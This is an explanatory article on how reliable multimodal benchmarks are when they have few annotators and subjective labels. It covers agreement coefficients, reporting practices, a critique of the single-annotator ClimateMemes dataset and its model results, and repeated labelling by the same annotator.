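# The reliability of multimodal benchmarks with few annotators and subjective labels

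## Benchmarks of images and text with subjective labels, and how agreement is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A multimodal benchmark combines at least two kinds of material, most often images and text, as in memes, news photographs with their articles, or video stills with transcripts. The systems tested are usually vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Each thing to label is called an item, and the answer counted as correct is its gold label. In the simplest case, a system's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label.

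Some gold labels are hardly in doubt, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Others require interpretation, such as whether a meme mocks climate policy or people who deny climate change, or whether a speaker in a video sounds sad or frustrated. These labels are subjective in that competent people who look carefully sometimes disagree. In many benchmarks, only one to three people decide these labels. A system that disagrees with such a label may be wrong, or it may have given an answer that another competent annotator would have chosen.

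### Stance and frame

Stance and frame are two kinds of subjective label that recur in this field, and a single meme can illustrate both. *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a climate meme based on a scene from *The Simpsons* in which Homer amends his son's complaint about the worst day of his life to the worst day "so far". The meme applies the joke to global warming.

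A meme's stance is the position it takes towards a named target, usually for, against or neither. Here the target is the claim that climate change is real, and the researchers labelled the meme "convinced" rather than "skeptical" or "neither". A frame is the aspect of an issue that an item stresses, such as its causes, costs or morality. This meme has two frames, "real" (warming is happening) and "impact" (the consequences are bad). Another meme could take the same stance but stress something else, such as that governments are doing too little. An item therefore has one stance towards a target but can have several frames. The words "convinced" and "impact" don't appear in the picture, so an annotator (a person who labels items) has to recognise the template, get the joke and infer what the meme's maker believes.

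### From items to gold labels

Researchers usually start by writing guidelines that define each label and give examples. They test the guidelines on a few items and revise them where annotators have trouble. Zhou and colleagues went through six rounds of revision and split one frame, "action", into four because it appeared too often to be informative. The annotators then label the items independently. If two people label the same items, which is called double annotation, researchers can measure how often the two chose the same label. The last step is adjudication, which settles disagreements by discussion, a vote or another person's decision.

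Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) spent about €6,300 in staff time, or about €88 per task, on a small hand-labelled dataset for *Who Annotates in NLP?*, their survey of how language researchers report annotation work. Twelve academics classified 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers, answering 26 questions about each task, with at least two people per paper and adjudication afterwards.

Labelling a meme takes less time than labelling a research paper, but the hours still add up. Assuming two minutes per meme, one annotator needs about 33 hours to label 1,000 memes, and each additional annotator adds another 33, not counting time spent resolving disagreements. Expert annotators, who have professional training in the subject of the labels, are more expensive and harder to find than lay annotators, who have none. Researchers therefore often have only two or three people label every item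 and use the majority label. In other cases, one person labels the whole dataset and a second relabels only a sample, as in ClimateMemes, the source of the *Simpsons* meme.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement, $P_o$, is the fraction of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two annotators who chose between two labels by tossing coins would agree on about half the items.

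Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items to which the first annotator gave label $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the share for the second. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random with these frequencies. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance.

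Cohen's formula covers two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of labels per item, and the labels need not come from the same people each time. For an item with $m$ labels, of which $n_c$ fall in category $c$, the agreement is the share of annotator pairs that match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)$$

If three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$, and $P_e$ is calculated from the label shares pooled across all annotators.

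Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha tolerates gaps, where some annotators skipped some items, and it accepts different definitions of distance between labels, so that "negative" against "neutral" can count as a smaller disagreement than "negative" against "positive". For plain categories, the version in *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of labels for audio recordings, comes down to these two quantities:

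$$D_o = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c o_{cc}, \qquad D_e = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c\,(n_c - 1)}{n\,(n - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels, and $n_c$ is now the number of times label $c$ appears in the dataset. The term $o_{cc}$ sums, over all items, the number of ordered pairs in which both labels are $c$, divided by one less than the number of labels on the item. With two annotators and no missing labels, $D_o$ is the share of items on which they disagree. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ.

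In that two-annotator case, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not mathematically equivalent to it, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes it. Kappa computes chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools them, which makes alpha almost identical to Scott's pi, an older coefficient. The difference is usually small. When one annotator uses a label much more often than the other, the agreement expected by chance is lower under kappa, so kappa comes out slightly higher than alpha.

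### What a lopsided label does

If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items about whether a frame is present, and each says "present" for half the items, chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If the frame is rare and each says "present" for only 10 items, but they still agree on 90, $P_e$ rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, about 0.44.

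The table adds alpha and two less common coefficients that James also covers. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S calculates chance agreement as if every label were equally likely. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement, designed for skewed data. The figures were calculated for this reference, assuming that the ten disagreements divide equally between the annotators.

| Measure | Labels split 50/50 | Labels split 90/10 |
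|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Statisticians call the drop in kappa a paradox, but it reflects real disagreement about which items contain the frame. In the skewed case, both annotators marked the frame on 5 items and only one marked it on 10 others, so they agreed on a third of the 15 items where anyone saw it. In the even case, they agreed on 45 of 55. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can recognise the rare frame, the kappa of 0.44 is a more useful warning than the AC1 of 0.88, which comes mostly from items where neither annotator saw the frame.

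In the hand-labelled set of Kunilovskaya and colleagues, annotators agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper stated its annotators' country of origin, yet alpha was −0.052. The only pattern that fits both figures is that the two annotators disagreed on eight of 71 tasks and never both answered yes. The researchers attribute the negative value to instability from very sparse positive cases and advise against reading it as substantive disagreement. That is reasonable with so few cases, but the labels provide no evidence that two people can find the same positive case.

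Small samples add uncertainty, so James asks for confidence intervals. For the 100 items above, the standard large-sample formula gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80 and 0.16 to 0.73 for the kappa of 0.44.

### Items with several labels

Agreement on frames is harder to count because two annotators can agree in part. For example, one might give the *Simpsons* meme the set {real, impact} and the other only {impact}. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels they share by the number of distinct labels they used between them, which here gives 1/2.

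MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items), which Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2006, is a stricter variant of the Jaccard index. It multiplies the Jaccard index by a second factor: 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. This treats leaving out a label as a milder disagreement than choosing a different one. For example, {real, impact} and {impact} score 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while {real, impact} and {real, cause} score 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

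Averaging Jaccard or MASI values over a dataset does not correct for chance agreement. To correct for it, researchers either use 1 − MASI as the distance in Krippendorff's alpha or treat each frame as a separate yes-or-no question and compute a kappa for each. The second method brings back the problem of rare labels.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers use two cut-offs for agreement, 0.80 and 0.67. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff recommended them in his 1980 textbook on content analysis, with firm conclusions drawn only from variables with reliability above 0.80 and tentative ones from those between 0.67 and 0.80. The cut-offs came from the working policy of a research team that studied television in the late 1960s, not from a model of how unreliable labels affect results. Krippendorff later called 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit" for alpha, though, as *Measuring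 Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) points out, he did not expect the guideline to apply to material such as translations.

In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published a rival scale that calls kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial on their scale but unacceptable by the other convention. James notes that such thresholds are "not universally accepted" and cites work that proposes replacing them, for complex or subjective tasks, with a comparison against what a repeat of the annotation achieves. He also cites a review of 591 language datasets, many of whose papers reported kappa-type figures without accounting for label imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

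The same alpha value can also describe different situations. The 2022 paper on complex annotation compares two datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, annotators' answers to the same item were clearly closer together than answers to different items, but in the other they were not. Alpha did not show this difference because it compares one average with another.

A sensible minimum depends on what the labels are used for. Labels good enough to show that one system beats another by 30 points may be useless for ranking two systems one point apart.

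### What agreement can and cannot establish

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is whether other annotators with the same guidelines would give the same labels. It does not guarantee validity, which is whether the labels capture the concept they are named after. For example, if guidelines assigned the frame "impact" to every meme with flames in it, two annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would only record whether each meme contains flames.

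*Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines nine datasets into a benchmark called MMLA. One of them, UR-FUNNY, is a humour dataset made from TED talks. Its labels come from markers of audience laughter at the punchline, not from annotators' judgements of humour, so anyone who repeated the procedure would get the same labels. Whether laughter is the same thing as humour is a question of validity, which agreement coefficients don't measure. This problem is harder to notice when annotators train together for weeks, because they can develop shared habits that raise agreement without making the labels reflect the concept any better.

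Disagreement also has two sources. Label noise is the difference between the recorded label and the label that careful annotation would give, for example because an annotator overlooked the caption, misread the guidelines or clicked the wrong box. Human label variation is lasting disagreement between careful annotators who read an item differently. For example, an annotator who reads the *Simpsons* meme as criticism of governments might add a frame about inadequate action, and would add it again after looking at the meme a week later.

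Kappa and alpha count noise and real differences of opinion alike, so to tell them apart, researchers also have to ask annotators for their reasons or show them the same items again. Adjudication works for noise because a second look usually finds the mistake. When opinions really differ, a vote replaces them with a single gold label, and a system that gives the minority's answer scores zero on that item. Researchers can instead keep the whole distribution of answers, and James cites evidence that models trained with information about individual annotators can perform better.

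### What researchers report

To judge a set of labels, a reader needs at least the number of annotators per item, a measure of agreement and some idea who the annotators were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied how often these details are available. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The counts refer to tasks because one paper can contain several.

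Papers gave the number of annotators per item for 1,729 tasks (65%). They gave no measure of agreement for 1,605 tasks (60%), including tasks where none applies, for instance because only one person did the work. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks without an agreement measure fell from 66% to 58%, but the share with a stated number of annotators per item also fell, from 69% to 63%. Papers on stance, sentiment, humour and similar subjects, where the annotator's background matters most, did not report more overall than the rest.

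The reporting rate for expertise is higher, at 86.5%, but it counts as reported 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Papers stated the level of expertise for 78% of the other 1,606 tasks. This figure is also uncertain, because two people who classified expertise in the hand-labelled set agreed on 52% of tasks. Their alpha was 0.35, compared with 0.54 for annotators per item and 0.82 for the agreement measure used. The survey also selected papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation, so actual reporting may be worse, and only 291 of the tasks have the topic label "multimodal".

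Papers described taking a majority vote for 336 tasks and keeping the annotators' disagreement as a distribution for 14.

### Agreement in nine multimodal datasets

MMLA gives an idea of the agreement values that multimodal datasets reach. Its datasets consist of short video clips with the speaker's words, and Zhang and colleagues list the annotation details of each one.

| Dataset and label | Annotators | Reported agreement |
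|---|---|---|
| MIntRec, speaker's intent | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.88 |
| MOSI, strength of sentiment | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.77 |
| Anno-MI, therapist's behaviour | 10 therapists | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| MIntRec2.0, speaker's intent | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.69 |
| MUStARD, sarcasm | 3 | Cohen's kappa 0.59 |
| Anno-MI, client's behaviour | 10 therapists | Fleiss' kappa 0.47 |
| MELD, emotion | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
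| IEMOCAP, emotion | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.40 |
| MELD and IEMOCAP, type of utterance | 3 experts | over 80% agreement |

The CH-SIMS v2.0 paper reports no agreement coefficient for its Chinese sentiment dataset, which had seven annotators, and none exists for UR-FUNNY. The rows are only roughly comparable. The 80% in the last row appears to be raw agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, so the value for MUStARD, which had three, must come from pairs of annotators or from a subset of the labels.

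Agreement can be high even when annotators choose from many labels. MIntRec has 20 intents, such as "thank", "complain" and "ask for help", and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, while MELD has seven emotions and a kappa of 0.43. MIntRec's extra annotators do not explain the difference, since Fleiss' kappa is an average over pairs of annotators and does not inherently rise with their number. Anno-MI offers the clearest comparison, because the same pool of ten therapists labelled both sides of its counselling conversations. They agreed far more on what the therapist was doing than on whether the client was moving towards change. Expertise cannot explain that gap, so it must come from the labels, from how evenly they were spread, or from what clients say.

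Four of the eight coefficients fall below 0.67. Zhang and colleagues call the two emotion values "acceptable reliability for emotion annotation", judging them by the standards of emotion research, where such values are common. Their view has some support, because the gold labels in MELD and IEMOCAP are majority votes of three annotators. A majority vote is usually more consistent than individual labels, and Fleiss' kappa measures only the agreement between individuals. Gold labels from a single annotator lack this added consistency.

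## Climate change memes labelled by one annotator

ClimateMemes, the dataset that contains the *Simpsons* meme, has three stance labels and eight frames. One person supplied all its gold labels. Zhou and colleagues published the dataset in November 2025 and reported their checks in enough detail for readers to work out how much can be concluded from them.

### From 2,015 images to 1,184 labelled memes

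The researchers searched Reddit communities with "meme" in their names for posts about climate and collected 2,015 images. Two master's students in computational linguistics kept the 1,184 they judged to be memes mainly about climate change, which came from 47 communities. Half came from r/ClimateMemes, a forum for climate activists, and the stance labels are correspondingly skewed, with 78.0% of the memes labelled "convinced", 17.2% "skeptical" and 4.8% "neither".

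The first author labelled all 1,184 memes. For stance, the annotator had to judge whether a meme's creator is convinced that climate change is real, but the guidelines define the labels more broadly. "Convinced" covers accepting environmental risks, supporting regulation and holding egalitarian values, while "skeptical" covers downplaying the risks, opposing regulation and putting individual freedom and commerce first. A meme that presents global warming as real but ridicules carbon taxes meets part of each definition, so the annotator has to decide which part determines the label.

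The labels also depend on whose stance is being labelled. Users of r/TheRightCantMeme, a left-wing forum, repost right-wing memes to mock them. Zhou and colleagues labelled 83.5% of the roughly 90 memes from this forum "skeptical" because they went by what the creator believed. Labelling the poster's stance instead would probably reverse most of those labels.

The *Simpsons* meme has two of the eight frames, "real" and "impact". "Hoax" is for memes that question whether politicians, the media or activists are honest about climate change, and "cause" is for those that blame human activity. The other four came from splitting "action": "allocation" is about who should act, "propriety" about whether current measures are appropriate or effective, "adequacy" about whether they are enough, and "prospect" about whether action can still succeed. The first author assigned 2,499 frame labels, an average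 of 2.11 per meme. Some frames are hard to tell apart. For example, a meme about paper straws could mean that straws are the wrong measure (propriety), that they are too small a measure (adequacy), or both.

The researchers estimate that the work took about 540 hours over the six rounds of guideline revision. As a check, one master's student in computational linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen memes using the same guidelines. Cohen's kappa for stance and the average MASI score for frames were both 0.83.

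### What a check on 200 memes can show

Together, the kappa of 0.83 and the label split give an estimate of how many memes the two annotators disagreed on. If both used the three stances as often in the sample as they occur in the whole dataset, chance agreement is $P_e = 0.780^2 + 0.172^2 + 0.048^2 \approx 0.640$. Raw agreement is then $P_o = 1 - 0.17 \times 0.360 \approx 0.94$, or about 12 disagreements in 200 memes. This estimate and the figures derived from it below were calculated for this report.

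A different random sample of 200 would have given a somewhat different kappa. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\kappa) = \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o\,(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items with two labels, and the 95% interval is $\kappa \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}(\kappa)$. Here the standard error is 0.047 and the interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92. Cohen published this formula together with kappa. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that it tends to overstate the error and gave a more accurate one. In their worked example, also with 200 items and three categories, the standard error falls from 0.062 to 0.054. For ClimateMemes, the correction moves either end of the interval by about 0.01 at most.

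Even the interval's lower bound, 0.74, is respectable for a subjective label. But the interval accounts only for which memes were sampled, not for which student was the second annotator. A different second annotator might have agreed with the first author more or less often.

The sample also provides little evidence of how reliably the annotators applied the rarest label, "neither". At 4.8%, only about ten of the 200 memes would be "neither". Suppose each annotator used that label ten times. They could have agreed on all ten, with all 12 disagreements between "convinced" and "skeptical". Or they could have agreed on only four, with each annotator labelling six more memes "neither" that the other labelled "convinced". The overall kappa is 0.83 in both cases, but the kappa for "neither" alone is 0.37 in the second. Zhou and colleagues give a single kappa for stance, so readers cannot tell which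 case is closer to the truth.

Checks of this size are normal. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Where researchers had measured agreement on only part of a dataset, the median subset was 200 items. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values. They recommend about 500 items to estimate an expected value of 0.8 to within 0.05. With labels as imbalanced as the stances in ClimateMemes, the same precision requires about 670 items, more than half the dataset.

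### Agreement on the eight frames

The researchers report a kappa for each frame in an appendix. The disagreements and intervals below are again based on the assumptions that the sample has the same label frequencies as the dataset and that each annotator used a given frame as often as the other did.

| Frame | Memes in dataset | Cohen's kappa | Implied disagreements in 200 | Approximate 95% interval |
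|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax | 387 | 0.87 | 12 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Prospect | 69 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Cause | 370 | 0.83 | 15 | 0.74–0.91 |
| Real | 269 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.71–0.91 |
| Allocation | 208 | 0.79 | 12 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Propriety | 382 | 0.78 | 19 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Adequacy | 419 | 0.74 | 24 | 0.64–0.84 |
| Impact | 395 | 0.71 | 26 | 0.61–0.82 |

All eight kappa values are above 0.7, which is good for frames. Their order is fairly uncertain because most of the intervals overlap. "Prospect" appears to be one of the most reliable frames, but its kappa is based on about a dozen memes, and two more disagreements would have lowered it to roughly 0.74. The weaker results for "impact" and "adequacy" matter more because these are the two most common frames in the dataset.

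The average MASI score of 0.83 is hard to reconcile with the per-frame kappas, which imply about 125 yes-or-no disagreements. If each disagreement concerned a different meme, and one annotator gave that meme two frames while the other gave it the same two plus a third, those memes would each score 4/9 and the average would be about 0.65. An average of 0.83 is possible only if the disagreements were concentrated on a minority of memes that the annotators interpreted quite differently, or if the researchers computed the score in another way. The individual labels from both annotators would show which explanation is correct.

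### What a score means with one annotator

A system's score on ClimateMemes is the share of items it labels as the first author did. The 984 memes outside the sample have no second label for comparison.

A single annotator's slips and habits affect scores differently. Slips, such as missing a caption, occur more or less at random, so they tend to lower the scores of all good systems. Habits are consistent ways of settling questions that the guidelines leave open. An annotator might always label memes about paper straws "adequacy" and never "propriety". A system with the same habit gains a point each time, while one with the opposite but equally defensible reading loses a point, just as it would if it had misunderstood the meme.

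For the text dataset in *Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph* (2020), one person marked the sentences that describe each research paper's contribution, and later went through the papers again. The annotator never marked titles in the first round and always marked them in the second. Each round is consistent, but a system that learned the rule of one would get the titles wrong in the other.

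Systems can learn an annotator's habits from labelled examples. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Geva, Goldberg and Berant could predict which annotator had written an example in widely used language benchmarks. In ClimateMemes, the same person labelled the training and test data, so a system that has learned that person's habits scores higher than one that interprets the memes equally well but hasn't learned them.

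Relying on one annotator is also a problem for the dataset's main finding, that frames are a strong signal of stance. The "hoax" frame appears in 78% of "skeptical" memes, and 76% of the memes with that frame are "skeptical". Much of this link is surely real, since calling climate change a hoax expresses skepticism. But the same person assigned both labels, and someone who has just decided that a meme is skeptical may be quicker to see a hoax frame in it. If different people had labelled stance and frames, this effect could not have inflated the link.

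Zhou and colleagues list "Only a Single Annotator" among their limitations. In their defence, they cite limited resources, the six revisions and the 540 hours. The agreement on the sample is a stronger argument. If the first author had personal habits that changed many stance labels, the student's labels would have differed more often. The two disagreed on about 12 of 200 memes, so such habits can account for about 6% of the stance labels, or 10% if agreement was higher in the sample by chance. Comparing their labels cannot detect habits that both annotators shared. The student may have acquired some during the project, and Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the student took part in the revisions.

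The argument from limited resources is weaker. If each of the six rounds covered every meme, one pass took about 90 hours, and a second person could have labelled the remaining 984 memes in about 75. That is considerable work, but it is about a seventh of the time the project had already spent on labelling.

### How the models scored

Zhou and colleagues tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Molmo-7B-D, and the text-only models they are built on, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. All four are small models from 2023 or 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. Published results for newer models on this dataset are hard to find, so the scores don't indicate how well current systems would do.

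The table shows results for prompts that included four labelled examples, chosen for their similarity to the test meme. Macro F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the system finds. The baseline always answers "convinced" for stance and "absent" for every frame.

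| Model and input | Stance accuracy | Stance macro F1 | Frame accuracy | Frame macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.85 | 29.80 | 73.83 | 43.98 |
| LLaVA, meme | 77.31 | 39.08 | 51.87 | 45.63 |
| LLaVA, meme and human caption | 86.55 | 56.68 | 49.96 | 44.18 |
| Molmo, meme | 47.06 | 28.16 | 60.37 | 52.60 |
| Molmo, meme and human caption | 72.27 | 49.53 | 62.74 | 54.24 |
| Mistral, words in the meme | 51.90 | 37.09 | 61.71 | 54.79 |
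| Mistral, human caption | 79.32 | 60.54 | 64.61 | 58.31 |
| Qwen, words in the meme | 49.16 | 34.06 | 64.02 | 55.45 |
| Qwen, human caption | 73.11 | 53.28 | 65.86 | 58.23 |

LLaVA has the best stance accuracy, 86.55%, which is less than six points above the baseline. The percentages for LLaVA and Molmo fit a test set of 238 memes, while the baseline comes from 235, so LLaVA's lead is between 13 and 16 memes. If the student's rate of disagreement holds for the test set, the student and the first author would disagree on the stance of about 14 memes. LLaVA's accuracy against the student's labels could then be anywhere from 81% to 92%, though both extremes are unlikely. Its lead over the baseline is about as large as the uncertainty in the labels.

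LLaVA does better on macro F1, 56.68 against 29.80, because it recognised some of the memes that were not labelled "convinced". But a third of that score depends on the "neither" label, which applies to only 13 memes in the test set. Finer breakdowns are even less reliable. LLaVA got the stance right for 80% of the memes with puns, but there were only five, so changing one gold label would move the result by 20 points.

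The frame results are more reliable. The best macro F1 was 58.78, from Mistral with a human caption and the corrected words in the meme, and no model was as accurate as the baseline, which never labels a frame as present. When two sets of yes-or-no labels use "present" equally often, macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$. The eight kappas average 0.79, so the student would have scored about 90 against the first author's labels, and even the lowest interval bound in the frame table, 0.61, corresponds to 80. Imperfect labels cannot explain the gap of 30 points between the student and the best model, so these models were bad at recognising the frames as the guidelines define them.

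### Captions that explain the joke

In these tests, no model without a human-written caption beat the baseline's accuracy on stance. The captions raised LLaVA's accuracy by 9 points and Molmo's by 25. Mistral, which received only the caption, had the highest macro F1 for stance.

The two master's students wrote these captions under instructions to describe concisely the message that the meme conveys. An invented caption for the *Simpsons* meme might read "The poster warns that every coming year will be hotter than this one." Writing that sentence requires interpreting the meme, which is most of what labelling its stance involves. The model then only has to sort a plain statement into one of three categories.

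The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Captions helped much more with stance, which a statement of the message usually reveals, than with frames, where Molmo gained less than two points of macro F1 and LLaVA lost one. Captions the models wrote themselves were less useful and lowered LLaVA's stance accuracy from 77.31% to 73.95%. A more innocent explanation, which is probably also true, is that the captions supplied facts the models lacked, such as who is in the picture or where the template comes from.

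The first author assigned the gold labels and students wrote the captions, so the captions are not copies of the labels. But the students had also decided which images counted as climate memes, and one of them may have been the student who relabelled the sample. If they interpreted memes much as the first author did, their captions give the model that interpretation, and a model that follows the caption will match the gold label even where an outsider would interpret the meme differently. A fair test would compare the students' captions with captions that only describe what is visible, and with captions by people outside the project who explain the message without having seen the guidelines. If the outsiders' captions helped the model as much as the students' did, shared habits of interpretation would not explain the improvement.

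The results with captions are therefore scores for a person and a model working together. They show that models of that generation had difficulty mostly in getting from the picture to its message, but they don't show that a model could label new memes that nobody has explained to it.

### Relabelling the same items weeks later

An annotator who works alone can still check whether they would give the same labels again. They draw a random sample, wait until they have forgotten their old answers, relabel the items in a new order without looking at the earlier labels, and compute kappa between the two rounds. This measures intra-annotator agreement, which textbooks call stability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) traces the term to Krippendorff and distinguishes it from reproducibility, which is agreement between different people. At two minutes per meme, relabelling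 200 memes takes less than seven hours.

Language researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported this intra-annotator agreement. One of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was surprised by the idea: "check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

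The interval between labelling rounds matters because people remember their answers. In most of the 56 papers, annotators repeated items within the same session. Two compared intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment, in which 16 crowdworkers relabelled 50 texts from each of four tasks, including offensive language and sentiment. The crowdworkers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so a random sample would probably have produced higher figures. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may come from individuals labelling inconsistently.

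An earlier experiment on hate speech produced almost the same figure without selecting for disputed texts. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 bilingual crowdworkers relabel 96 texts after two to eight weeks, half of them in the other language. The crowdworkers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), and changing the language did not lower this rate. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The group's majority label was much more stable, at 88.4% (kappa 0.77), but a single annotator's labels cannot gain stability from a majority vote.

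Crowdworkers given a one-paragraph definition are a poor comparison for an author who spent months on the guidelines. Results for people with more training vary widely. The 2023 paper cites a kappa of 0.89 for closely supervised experts who labelled abusive language. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts who labelled some sentences twice chose the same category 71% to 90% of the time, and their changes clustered in sentences that fitted several categories, as memes with overlapping frames do.

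The lowest values come from someone who had written the labelling scheme. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. The scheme did not define its categories, so these values show the risk of using undefined labels more than they predict how consistent the ClimateMemes labels would be. They do show that a person can invent categories and still apply them inconsistently.

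Annotators sometimes change a label because they have come to understand the task better. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones. They had evidently moved towards a shared understanding of the task, and their first scores were less reliable. The meme project went through six rounds of revision, so the annotator's early labels may also be less reliable than the later ones.

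For stance in ClimateMemes, agreement with the student's labels already limits how inconsistent the first author's labels can be. If all 12 disagreements were slips by the first author, about 6% of the first author's labels would be slips, and two independent rounds of labelling by the first author would still match about 88% of the time. For "impact", with 26 disagreements, the same reasoning gives only about 76%, so a second round would be more informative. It would be most useful on the disputed memes, where it could help separate slips from lasting differences in interpretation.

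It is hard to confirm that repeated labels separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that annotators who repeat their own labels but disagree with each other indicate a subjective item, while annotators who change their own labels indicate an ambiguous one. When they asked two researchers to classify the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, the answers did not match the rule's predictions, and the researchers barely agreed with each other on three of the four tasks.

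High self-agreement is also no evidence that the labels are right. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced its own judgements of 50 research papers more closely than human annotators reproduced theirs, but cautions that this does not make the model more accurate. Likewise, a person who always labels paper-straw memes "adequacy" will do so again a month later, and only a second annotator can show that other people would label them differently.

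## News photographs labelled for frames by two annotators

When two people label every item, researchers can see which labels are disputed, but they still have to decide how to score them. In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had two annotators label 600 news photographs and counted a frame as correct if either annotator had chosen it.

The researchers used the photographs to check a much larger set of machine labels. They collected about 500,000 articles with their pictures, published by 28 US news outlets between May 2023 and April 2024. They used two models from 2024, the language model Mistral-7B to label the texts and the vision-language model Pixtral-12B to label the pictures. The models could assign each item several frames or none from a list of 15 generic frames meant to fit any policy issue, such as "economic", "morality", "public opinion"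 and "quality of life".

No benchmark of photographs with frame labels existed, so two of the paper's authors, both graduate students, made one. They selected 600 photographs from across the topics and months, adapted the guidelines from an earlier study of social media posts, and added example pictures for each frame. Their labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.393 and a mean Jaccard index of 0.614.

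### Why alpha and the Jaccard index differ

An alpha of 0.393 is far below the usual cut-offs, while 0.614 sounds tolerable. Both figures describe the same labels.

Part of the gap arises because alpha corrects for chance agreement and the mean Jaccard index does not. If each annotator had given every photograph exactly one label, the mean Jaccard index would equal raw agreement, 61.4%. Alpha would then be 0.393 if two labels drawn at random from the dataset matched 36% of the time, which happens when, for instance, one label covers somewhat more than half the photographs.

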